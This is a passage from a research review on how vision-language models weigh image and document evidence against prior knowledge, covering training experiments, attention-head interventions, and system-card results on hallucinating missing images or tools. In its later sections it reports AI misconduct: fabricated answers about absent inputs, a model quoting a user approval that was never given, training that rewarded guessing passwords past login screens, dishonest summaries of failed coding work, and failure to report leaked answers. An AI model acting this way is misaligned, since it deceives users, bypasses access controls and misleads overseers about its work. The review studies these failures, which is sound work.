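That may help explain why Alam's result was less favourable. His reinforcement learning rewarded single answers, without a chance to revise them, and it reduced accuracy under the opposite rule. The drop was smaller than with supervised training, but reinforcement learning also usually taught the trained rule less well, so it may just have changed the model less. In the leg-counting experiment, it had no clear advantage.

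The quality of the examples also matters. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to the training data to explain the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and tries to improve generalization by filtering that data. It also notes cases where supervised training on another model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning.

### The missing experiment

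Of these studies, only the leg-counting one trained models on one kind of altered image and tested them on clearly different kinds. None tested a single trained model on all three of these: new kinds of altered images, images too poor to read, and documents that contradict its prior knowledge.

A proper experiment could start with the leg-counting data and make several changes:

1. Train on animals with extra, missing and normal numbers of legs, with the same question for each, so that no single answer is a safe guess.

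2. Train one comparison model on plain shapes, to show how much of the gain comes from better counting. Train another on the animal questions without the pictures, to show how much comes from the text.

3. Choose the other conflicts before training, and keep them out of every decision about settings.

4. Include tests without a familiar answer, such as the plain shapes that Wang and colleagues used. They also replaced the names of objects with phrases such as "target object".

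5. Check that the model still knows what is usual. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks both what colour the object is "here" and what colour it is "usually".

6. Blur the pictures in steps, so that at some point the usual answer becomes the better one.

The last step matters because untrained models already have trouble with it. When Luo and colleagues showed GPT-4o degraded pictures, it gave the expected answer less reliably than with no picture, even when that answer was correct.

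The results would then separate three explanations that look identical on five-legged dogs. The table shows what each predicts after training on legs.

| Test | The model only counts legs better | The model always follows the input | The model weighs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple banana, clear picture | No change | Better | Better |
| Normal dog, blurred so that a shadow resembles a fifth leg | Little change | Worse | No worse |
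| Five-legged dog, "How many legs do dogs usually have?" | No change | Possibly worse | No change |
| Reliable document that contradicts the model's knowledge | No change | Better | Better |
| Document with an obvious misprint | No change | Worse | No worse |

The test would need to be larger than ViLP. To detect a rise from 30% to 35% reliably, researchers would need about 1,400 questions for each kind of conflict, or fewer if they compared the models question by question. The training would take little compute, since Khayatan and colleagues trained each of their models within six hours on a single graphics processor. Most of the work would go into preparing the blurred pictures and flawed documents, because someone has to establish how strong the evidence in each one is before deciding which answer is right.

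## Does training change how a model uses the image, or only what it says?

For most training methods, nobody has checked whether training changes how the model uses the image. The closest comparison so far found that one kind of preference training made a model attend slightly more to the image, and that ordinary DPO had a smaller effect. Other studies show that altering a small part of the network can push a model towards the image or towards its prior, but they don't show that training makes the same alteration.

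A model's answers often can't show whether training changed how it uses the image. After training, two models may both stop mentioning a sink that isn't in the picture, one because it relies more on the image and the other because it learned a shortcut that uses only the text. Studying the models' internals could distinguish these cases.

A vision-language model passes text and image tokens through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between tokens. A head's attention weights set how much it copies from each token. The state of the last token after the final layer determines the next word. Researchers can read the attention weights, or they can alter part of the network and see whether the answer changes. Altering the network gives stronger evidence, because a head can attend to part of an image without affecting the answer.

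### Attention before and after training

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5 7B before and after training. They used questions about text in images, each with a box marking where the answer is. They divided the average attention inside the box by the average attention outside it. They also measured accuracy on questions where this ratio exceeded 14, meaning the model was already attending to the right place.

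| Training | Attention inside the box ÷ outside | Accuracy when the ratio exceeds 14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.73 | 66.3 |
| DPO on human corrections | 15.57 | 65.7 |
| P²-DPO | 18.71 | 70.1 |

Ordinary DPO focused the model's attention a little more but didn't make its answers more accurate when it attended to the right place. P²-DPO, whose preference pairs come from altered images, improved both the focus and this accuracy.

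The change in attention was smaller than the table suggests. The table's ratios for the original model and P²-DPO match the appendix's figures for layer 14 alone, where attention was already highly focused. Averaged over all layers, the ratio rose only from 5.54 to 5.64. On the training examples, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of attention going to the image rose from 19.7% to 20.6%.

Their training adjusted only the attention parts of the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged, so the gain in accuracy must come from how the language model used the same image data. Other methods may work differently. *CHiP* (2025) reports that ordinary DPO reduced hallucination more when the vision encoder was trained too, although the paper's own method did not benefit. But a lower hallucination rate doesn't show that the encoder got better at processing images, because training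 more of the model also gives it more ways to fit the text.

*TARS* (2025) presents attention maps in which a DPO-trained model gives too much weight to words with no basis in the image. The maps compare DPO with the paper's own method, so they don't show whether DPO caused the problem.

### Where the image and the prior compete

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) studied this competition in three 7-billion-parameter models without training them further. Their dataset, Visual CounterFact, contains recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and pairs of objects with their relative sizes reversed, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models were right more than 80% of the time. When asked about "most strawberries", their accuracy fell to between 38% and 47% because they often named the colour in the picture.

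This is the opposite of the error with the five-legged dog. One possible reason is that colour covers the whole object and is easy to detect, whereas an extra leg is a small detail that the model has to count.

The researchers applied each model's final output step to its internal state after every layer to see how the answer developed. They concluded that models start with the answer from the prior and switch to the one from the image in the middle and later layers. But the evidence for this switch is much stronger in LLaVA-NeXT than in the other two models. With recoloured pictures and questions about "most" objects, the leading answer switched between these two in 58% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro.

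The researchers then tried to steer the answers. They showed each model the same altered picture with a "this" question and a "most" question, and averaged the difference between the resulting internal states. Adding this difference to the model's state pushed its answers towards the image, and subtracting it pushed them towards the prior.

| Answers changed by steering (%) | Colour, towards image | Colour, towards prior | Size, towards image | Size, towards prior |
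|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0 | 46.3 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

Steering therefore works in both directions, but better towards the image. The figures are for questions the model initially got wrong and the layers where steering worked best. The researchers also built and tested the steering on the same dataset, so it may work less well on other data.

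Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, traced a similar conflict to individual attention heads. They showed models pictures of unusual scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, along with an unfinished sentence, such as "The wolf is howling at the". With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual completion, such as "moon", 27% of the time.

Ortu and colleagues picked 20 attention heads that favoured the image and 20 that favoured the usual answer, mostly in the last layers. Weakening the first group's attention to the image and strengthening the second group's attention to the text raised the share of usual answers to 74%. The reverse change lowered it to 16%. In Gemma 3 12B, the share rose from about 20% to as much as 83%. Changing 100 random heads had little effect.

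Suppressing the image-favouring heads did not change accuracy on POPE, the test of whether an object is present, but removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. The models apparently needed these heads to resolve conflicts but not for ordinary recognition. Training could therefore change how a model handles conflicts without changing its POPE score, and a better POPE score is weak evidence that the model handles conflicts differently.

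### Removing the prior

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* used the recoloured objects to test which heads a model needs to give an object's usual colour. It tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, using only pictures for which the model could correctly report both the colour "here" and the colour "usually". Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads stood out, and most of these helped the model give the answer the question called for. Switching off the helpful heads changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but it changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the colour in the picture.

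The same pattern appeared with other kinds of conflict, such as a snowplow clearing sand, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples. In these examples, switching off the heads changed 38–59% of the usual answers and 4–14% of the image-based ones.

These results suggest that training could produce misleading gains by only weakening such heads. The model would do better on altered pictures, but it would also name the colour in the picture when asked what colour the object usually is.

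However, the researchers acknowledge that some heads may respond to whether the question says "here" or "usually" rather than weigh evidence. When they kept the question the same and changed the picture, they found a strongly overlapping set of heads. Switching those off changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the image-based answers, so the image does not always override prior knowledge as easily as the first experiment suggests.

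### Directing attention to the parts that matter

Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether models attend too little to the parts they have to count. Each altered image in CounterCount comes with a box around the changed part and an outline of the whole object. Their overlap shows which image tokens contain the evidence, such as a rabbit's extra ears.

When Qwen3-VL 8B answered correctly, the last token gave these image tokens 35.2% more attention than when it answered incorrectly. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 19.6%. This is only a correlation, since an extra ear that is large and clear could both attract more attention and be easier to count.

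The researchers therefore changed the attention directly, without training. In selected heads, they multiplied the weight on each marked token by two or three, then rescaled all the weights to add up to one. If 2% of a head's attention was on the ears, tripling would raise that to about 6%. In some versions, they also hid the rest of the image from those heads.

Accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, with gains ranging from 0.9 points for Gemma 4 31B to 5.8 for Qwen3-VL 8B. The share of answers that gave the usual count fell by 4.0 points. Because the change added no information to the image tokens, the models must already have had some evidence that they weren't using.

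But attention to the marked parts seems to explain only a small part of the problem. Across all 16 models in the study, accuracy was 42 points lower on altered images than on ordinary ones, so a gain of 3.3 points closes less than a tenth of the gap. This gain is optimistic, because people had marked the right place and the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for each model. They describe it as an upper bound, though they note that settings they didn't try might work better.

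Changing the image itself worked about as well. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, and average accuracy rose by 4.3 points, probably because the animal became harder to recognize.

### Turning down the components behind false answers

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the parts of five models that lead them to report absent objects. Their method, activation patching, takes three runs for each picture and question:

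1. Run the model normally and save the output of every component, meaning the attention part or the other main part of each layer.

2. Run it again with enough noise added to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance.

3. Repeat the noisy run with one component's output restored from the normal run, and measure how far the model moves towards the correct answer.

The researchers did this for 1,000 POPE questions per model. They labelled a component "grounding" if restoring it helped more when the model had originally answered correctly, and "hallucination" if it helped more when the model had wrongly said an object was there. Each model had 26 to 48 such components.

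The labels are less clear-cut than they sound, because a grounding component may carry whatever the model has concluded about the image, even if that conclusion is wrong. When a model had answered wrongly, restoring a grounding component usually pushed it towards the wrong answer. This result is partly built into the method, because the restored output comes from a run that ended in that answer.

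Liu and colleagues then multiplied the output of the hallucination components by 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model. For LLaVA-1.6, they changed only the ten strongest. The table includes an estimate of how many real objects the models missed. This estimate is based on the reported accuracy and assumes that half of the questions were about objects in the picture.

| POPE questions | Absent objects reported as present (%) | Present objects missed, estimated (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
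|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 15 → 22 | 88.2 → 87.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 18 → 20 | 88.5 → 88.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 12 → 26 | 84.8 → 84.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 8 → 22 | 88.4 → 86.4 |
| InternVL3 14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 9 → 15 | 88.0 → 87.8 |

False reports fell by 40–76%, but overall accuracy did not improve in any model, so the models must have missed more objects that were there. Much of the effect therefore seems to be a greater tendency to say "no". The choice of components still mattered, because false reports rose slightly on average in the three models where the researchers scaled random components instead. Completely switching off the grounding components reduced all five models to chance.

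The researchers also applied the same changes, without further adjustment, to AMBER's questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

| Change in false "yes" answers on AMBER (points) | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | −2.2 | Less than 1 | −16.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | −3.0 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −10.8 | −9.5 | −6.5 |
| InternVL3 8B | −3.4 | −8.6 | −15.8 |
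| InternVL3 14B | Less than 1 | −1.5 | +1.0 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that mistakes about objects and relations come largely from priors, whereas mistakes about attributes may come from poor perception. The results only partly fit, since two models improved on attributes and two barely changed on relations. The correct answer to every AMBER question they used was "no", so a greater tendency to say "no" would also raise scores. That tendency probably isn't the whole explanation, because a uniform shift towards "no" should have raised scores more evenly.

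### Comparing a model with its earlier self

These experiments show the effects of changes that researchers impose on a model, not what the model learns in training. Turning down certain components reduces false reports, but training could produce the same result by changing others. Liu and colleagues' data makes this more likely because it shows that the components overlap a great deal. Restoring a whole group of them at once had, on average, only about a third of the effect predicted by adding up their separate effects.

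No published study seems to have used such interventions on the same model before and after preference training. A useful study would compare the original model, a version trained on preference pairs, and a version trained on the same pairs with the images removed. It would test all three on pairs of images that differ only in the detail that determines the answer.

The first thing to measure is how much that detail changes the model's odds. Suppose the original model gives odds of 20 to 1 that a kitchen has a sink when it does, and 3 to 1 when it doesn't. Two kinds of training could correct the second answer:

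| | Odds with the sink | Odds without it | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 6.7 |
| The model mentions sinks less readily | 3.3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 6.7 |
| The model makes more use of the picture | 20 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 40 |

Both trained models now answer correctly for both pictures, but only the last one responds more strongly to the sink.

Researchers would then need to look inside the model to find the source of any increase. They could train one simple classifier to detect the sink from the vision encoder's output and another to detect it from the last token's state. If only the second became more accurate after training, the language model would be passing on more of what the encoder already detected. They could also undo the training one layer at a time to see where the gain disappears. If it disappears when they restore the original weights of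 the heads that supply the usual answer, the trained model should also be worse at saying what colour strawberries usually are.

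## What happened when frontier models were trained to admit that evidence is missing?

In situations that resembled their training, OpenAI's models became much more likely to admit that evidence was missing. They improved far less on other unanswerable questions, and a later version went back to answering most questions about missing images.

OpenAI used rewards rather than preference pairs to train models to admit that evidence is missing. The training did not cover evidence that contradicts a prior. When an image is missing, the model has no evidence to weigh and only has to recognize that the image isn't there and say so.

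### Rewards for admitting failure

GPT-5 is a reasoning model, trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This training can encourage bluffing. Suppose a model has to read a number off a missing chart and guesses correctly 5% of the time. If only correct answers earn a point, guessing earns an average of 0.05 points and admitting that the chart is missing earns nothing.

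OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes how the company changed this incentive. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks covered three situations in which earlier models had often misled users:

1. Coding tasks had an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as a lack of network access.

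2. Some questions required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had switched off or set to return errors.

3. Some requests lacked something important, such as the image that the question was about.

OpenAI then compared GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3. One test used questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with all the charts removed.

| Test | What it measures | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
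|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv without images | Deceptive answers | 87 | 9 |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive answers | 61 | 11 |
| Impossible coding tasks | Deceptive answers | 47 | 17 |
| AbstentionBench | Abstentions when the model should abstain (recall) | 44 | 53 |

The first three tests closely resemble the training. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is broader and includes questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer. Compared with o3, GPT-5 gave about nine-tenths fewer deceptive answers about missing charts but had only about a sixth fewer failures on AbstentionBench.

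This looks like weak transfer, though the two measures are different. A model can fail to abstain without deceiving anyone, for example by choosing one reading of an ambiguous question. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI did not compare GPT-5 with a version that lacked this training.

These scores also don't show how often GPT-5 declines when it should answer. A model that reported every image as missing would get a perfect score on the CharXiv test, and recall on AbstentionBench leaves out questions the model should answer.

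SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. Without web access, a model's only evidence is what it remembers. Under that condition, GPT-5 answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, so it presumably declined about 5%. o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% incorrectly, so it almost never declined. The change was much larger for the smaller GPT-5 model, which declined about half of the questions, compared with about 1% for its predecessor, o4-mini. OpenAI worked separately on reducing factual errors, so this change may have little to do with the impossible tasks.

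Admitting that an image is missing is also a different skill from noticing what an image shows. GPT-5 still miscounted the legs on nearly all the altered animals in VLMBias.

In real use, the improvement was smaller in absolute terms because deception was already uncommon. OpenAI used another model to monitor the written reasoning behind a large sample of responses, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a set of labeled conversations, about a fifth of the monitor's flags were false alarms, and it missed about a sixth of the deceptive cases.

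### The setback in GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was much more willing than GPT-5.1 to answer questions about missing images.

| Rate of deception or attempted answers (%) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv without images, strict output rules | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| CharXiv without images, lenient output rules | 34.1 | 54.0 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4 | 9.1 |
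| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6 | 25.6 |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| Real traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |

OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this rule cannot report that the image is missing. GPT-5.2 followed the rule instead of abstaining.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, as OpenAI acknowledges. Under strict rules, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 54.5 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1. Under lenient rules, which allowed the models to mention the missing image, the difference was still about 20 points. GPT-5.1 behaved almost identically under both sets of rules, so the conflict between format and honesty did not affect it in the same way.

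Strict formats are also where a made-up answer can do the most harm. If a program requires an integer and the model returns one, nothing in the answer shows that the image failed to load.

OpenAI found a more innocent cause in the coding tasks, some of which described a codebase that didn't match the one GPT-5.2 had been given. The model tended to write the whole missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model was trying to do what the user asked and did not claim success without trying.

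The fall in deception in real traffic is compatible with the missing-image result. The monitoring covered many kinds of deception, including false statements about tools, invented citations and claims to be working in the background. If few real users forget to attach an image, the overall rate can fall even as missing-image failures become more common.

Comparisons between the two system cards are less reliable than comparisons within one. On the missing-image test, GPT-5's 9% counts answers that OpenAI classified as deceptive, while GPT-5.1's 34% counts any attempt to answer. A response that mentions the missing chart and then offers a guess might count only toward the second figure. The two models had similar scores on broken tools (11% and 9.4%) and coding (17% and 17.6%), which suggests that at least part of GPT-5.1's apparent setback on the missing-image test came from the change in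 measurement.

The difference between GPT-5.2's own two scores is easier to interpret. It declined to answer 46% of the questions under lenient rules but only 11% under strict ones. So in many cases it could recognize that it lacked the image, but whatever it had learned about missing evidence did not stop it from answering when the format instructions discouraged it from admitting that.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

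Models from other companies also describe images that they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any images to models including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered 20 categories, including medicine, geography and reading text in pictures.

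GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a "mirage". On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

The models invented different details for the same question. When Asadi and colleagues asked which celestial object an image showed, GPT-4.1 described Saturn's rings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described craters on the Moon, and Gemini 3 Pro described the polar ice cap on Mars. Gemini 3 Pro also gave an exact count of 98 people for a nonexistent crowd.

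Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made the problem worse, and most of them produced mirages 90–100% of the time. People normally add this instruction to make a model rely on the image. Here it falsely implied that there was an image, and the models accepted that premise, much as they accept questions about a baseball cap that the batter isn't wearing.

The gap between this result and GPT-5's 9% in OpenAI's own test may arise partly because the two tests used different questions and different definitions of failure. Asadi and colleagues also ran some models with reasoning reduced or switched off, whereas OpenAI tested the reasoning version. GPT-5 may also have learned to recognize some kinds of missing image better than others, but neither study tested this directly.

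The same models also noticed missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the interfaces that developers use. Adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of this advantage.

The invented medical findings were often serious. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached, without attaching one, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases outnumbered normal results and refusals combined. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

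A model's prior for a missing image need not match how common things are in the world. Most moles are harmless, but the model often diagnosed cancer from a mole photograph it had never received. This may be because people write more about images that show disease, but the study did not test the cause of the bias.

### How much of a score survives without the images

Asadi and colleagues also repeated the blind baselines of 2015 with current models. They measured how much of its accuracy each model kept without the images:

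mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The average across four models and six benchmarks was 70–80%. Individual benchmarks averaged between 60% and 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

These figures don't measure honesty. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompts told the models that they must select exactly one answer, so they could not abstain. The formula also doesn't correct for lucky guesses. A model with 80% accuracy would keep 31% of its score by guessing at random on four-option questions, and 63% on yes/no questions.

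The paper gives enough detail about three models and three benchmarks to calculate the accuracies themselves.

| Accuracy without images → with images (%) | Random guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 → 76.0 | 49.6 → 68.0 | 44.6 → 81.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 → 65.5 | 49.2 → 65.9 | 37.9 → 77.8 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 → 61.5 | 44.9 → 63.5 | 32.1 → 68.8 |

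All three models did well above chance without the images, but the images still helped a lot. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them, keeping only about half of its score. On the last two benchmarks, its gain from the images was larger than its accuracy without them. Asadi and colleagues say that the gain was smaller than the accuracy without images for every model and benchmark they tested, so their headline claim is somewhat stronger than these counts support.

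They then removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the models still scored 67–73% with images, so they were clearly using the images. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they scored only 15–23%, about as well as random guessing. A model can therefore use images well in one field and barely benefit from them in another, and its overall score won't show the difference.

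The cleaned scores are probably too low. Removing the questions whose wording points to the right answer leaves a larger share of questions whose wording points to a wrong one. The remaining questions therefore come closer to testing whether the image can override a model's language prior, which it rarely did on the microscopy questions.

The most extreme result came from a model that could not process images. Asadi and colleagues trained this three-billion-parameter model on 100,000 question-answer pairs from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

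That model had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, as the blind network of 2015 had done with VQA v1. Such patterns are a problem for training as well as testing, because a model rewarded for correct answers to questions like these can get most of the reward without learning anything about X-rays, and it also practices describing findings it has not seen.

### Pretending and guessing

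GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the warning than without it in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when it treats the image as missing. They suggest that when it acts as if there were an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark, some of which it may have picked up from leaked test questions. In support of this, just naming the benchmark in the prompt made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate.

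There are simpler explanations. The instruction to guess also asked the model to give a reason for its choice, which may have affected the answer. A model told to guess may also put less effort into the question. The researchers acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism.

A blind baseline that tells the model to guess may underestimate how well the model can score without the image. Leaving out the image without telling the model gives a fairer comparison with its normal score.

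### Missing attachments and unavailable tools

Anthropic tests for a similar failure without images. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports results on two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to do something, such as run code or read a file, that requires a tool it doesn't have. In the other, the prompt refers to something that isn't there, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation. The model should say what is missing instead of inventing it.

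Earlier Claude models often wrote a fake tool call and fake results. Mythos Preview consistently said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, Mythos Preview avoided fabrication on 84.8% of the tool prompts, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5.

The comparison is unfair to Opus 4.6 because Anthropic picked prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. Opus 4.6 would have looked better on a random sample. The selection may also have made Opus 4.5 look worse, if the two models share weaknesses, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

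By June, Anthropic had results for three more models, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.

| Prompts answered without fabrication (%) | Unavailable tools | Missing references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95 | 91 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87 | 82 |

Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, but it invented missing references on 18% of prompts, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. With 500 prompts, that difference is too large to be chance, but the two-point difference on unavailable tools could be due to chance.

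Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos 5 tended to attempt an answer rather than decline. This tendency helped on factual questions, because the model had more knowledge than its predecessors and gave more correct answers on most tests. When the prompt lacked necessary information, the same tendency led the model to make things up.

The same card also shows that a model can be reliable about one kind of missing information and unreliable about another. Mythos 5 rejected false premises more consistently than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7, though both handled missing references better than it did. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 for the exact command to run a program that was absent from its training data, with no way to look the command up. It never made up a confident answer.

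These tests compare finished models, so they can't show which part of training caused a change. Anthropic describes reducing hallucinations as a core aim of its training, but several other things also changed between these models.

### When training rewards making things up

Later in June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported a clear increase in fabricated information during reinforcement learning, especially on tasks that did not provide enough information to solve them.

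One example closely resembles GPT-5.2's problem with strict formats. A user asked for the total price of three water heaters and told the model to reply with only the dollar figure. The model needed information from websites and a catalogue, but it had no tools. In its private reasoning, it considered several totals and called one of them "pure speculation". It settled on $8,400, and the user would have seen only that number.

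Yet the finished Sonnet 5 was less likely than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, to hallucinate missing inputs in Anthropic's automated audit. In the audit, one model tests another in about 2,900 simulated sessions and a third scores the results. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because training tasks that demand a single number create more pressure to invent one than most audit conversations do.

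In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reported a further improvement. In a larger audit of about 4,100 sessions, the new model hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models. These scores are not comparable with those from the two sets of 500 prompts because the audit used a broader measure, which covers misrepresenting files, tool results and earlier messages.

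The new model also declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. If a general inclination to answer caused both incorrect answers and invented inputs, the new model should have invented more inputs too. The measures differ, but the results suggest that a model can become more willing to answer factual questions while becoming less likely to invent missing inputs.

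Serious cases still occurred in Anthropic's own use of the model, though rarely. In one, the model needed the user's approval to delete something and quoted an approval that the user had never written.

The September card also describes training that accidentally did the reverse of OpenAI's experiment. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and the training rewarded models that got past the screen, including by guessing common passwords. Anthropic then tested the model on login screens in other settings, and it tried to guess the login details in every run.

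Anthropic concluded that the habit had spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. But the other Claude models in the test also guessed every time, so the faulty tasks in this training run may not have been the main cause. Anthropic removed the affected tasks from later training and added new ones to discourage such behaviour.

### Leaving failures out

A model can also mislead by leaving something out. For the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic gave models records of coding tasks that had gone wrong, for example with failing tests or unfinished features, and asked them to summarize the work. To make the test hard, Anthropic chose records in which the original model had misled the user. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other versions tested.

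This failure is different from inventing a result, and a test that only checks for fabricated details could miss it. The user may still believe that the work succeeded. Models also may not disclose a problem when asked to. In another of Anthropic's tests, models could come across leaked answers while solving a problem. Even when Mythos 5 was instructed to report any leaked information it saw, it failed to do so in about a quarter of the runs in which it had seen some.

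## Does training to follow documents improve judgement, or make models credulous?

Training language models to follow documents makes them repeat false claims from documents more often, because the usual training rewards them for doing so. Even without such training, models often give up a correct belief when a document contradicts it. A few experiments have taught models to weigh evidence better, but those experiments used simple recommendation tasks or gave the model a clear image to check the text against.

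### When a document contradicts what a model knows

Many AI systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a practice called retrieval-augmented generation. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, known as a knowledge conflict, the document may be more recent, or it may be wrong.

Suppose a model remembers the maximum daily dose of a drug as 30 mg, and a document gives a different figure. Suppose also that the source is right 95% of the time, and that one in ten of its errors would produce this particular figure. By Bayes' rule, the document multiplies the odds of its figure over 30 mg by 190 (0.95 ÷ 0.005). Whether the model should now prefer the document's figure depends on how plausible that figure was beforehand.

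| Document | Odds of its figure against 30 mg, before reading | Odds after reading | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source right 95% of the time, gives 45 mg | 1 to 90 | 190 to 90 | 45 mg |
| Source right 95% of the time, gives 300 mg | 1 to 9,000 | 190 to 9,000 | 30 mg |
| Source right 60% of the time, gives 45 mg | 1 to 90 | 15 to 90 | 30 mg |

A model that always follows the document gets only the first case right. Some questions call for following the document even if it is wrong, such as "What dose does this leaflet recommend?" But if the user wants to know the safe dose, the model has to judge whether the document is right.

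### Rewarding the document's answer

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, used preference pairs to make models follow documents. They built the pairs from facts about popular subjects, which the models probably knew well:

1. They took a chain of facts, such as that the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom and that its head of state is Charles III.

2. GPT-4 wrote a passage containing the facts, and the researchers replaced some of the names. In one altered passage, Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.

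3. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred answer is Komšić and the rejected answer is Charles III.

The researchers then trained four small open models with ordinary DPO. The last column of the table covers altered passages from Natural Questions, a separate dataset.

| Answers that follow the altered passage (%) | One false fact | A chain of false facts | Natural Questions |
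|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 | 50.8 → 88.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 21.7 → 48.9 | 60.7 → 98.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 14.1 → 46.7 | 54.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 10.0 → 54.9 | 54.8 → 92.5 |

The effect clearly transferred to new passages. It also transferred to another task, in which the prompt lists changes to known facts and the model has to reason from them. Mistral's accuracy on this task, measured with one worked example in the prompt, rose from 53.6% to 74.2%.

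Bi and colleagues also tested whether the training had damaged the models' knowledge. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by about two points at most. But TruthfulQA supplies no documents, so this shows only that the models still knew their facts when nothing contradicted them. No test gave models credit for rejecting a false passage. In the main test, every altered passage was false, and models scored higher when they accepted more of them.

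Later work has the same goal. In *SI-FACT*, Fu (2025) has the model generate its own examples of faithful and unfaithful answers, then trains it to separate them. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds Bi and colleagues' altered passages to its training data to make models rely less on memory and more on retrieved evidence.

### Why this teaches obedience

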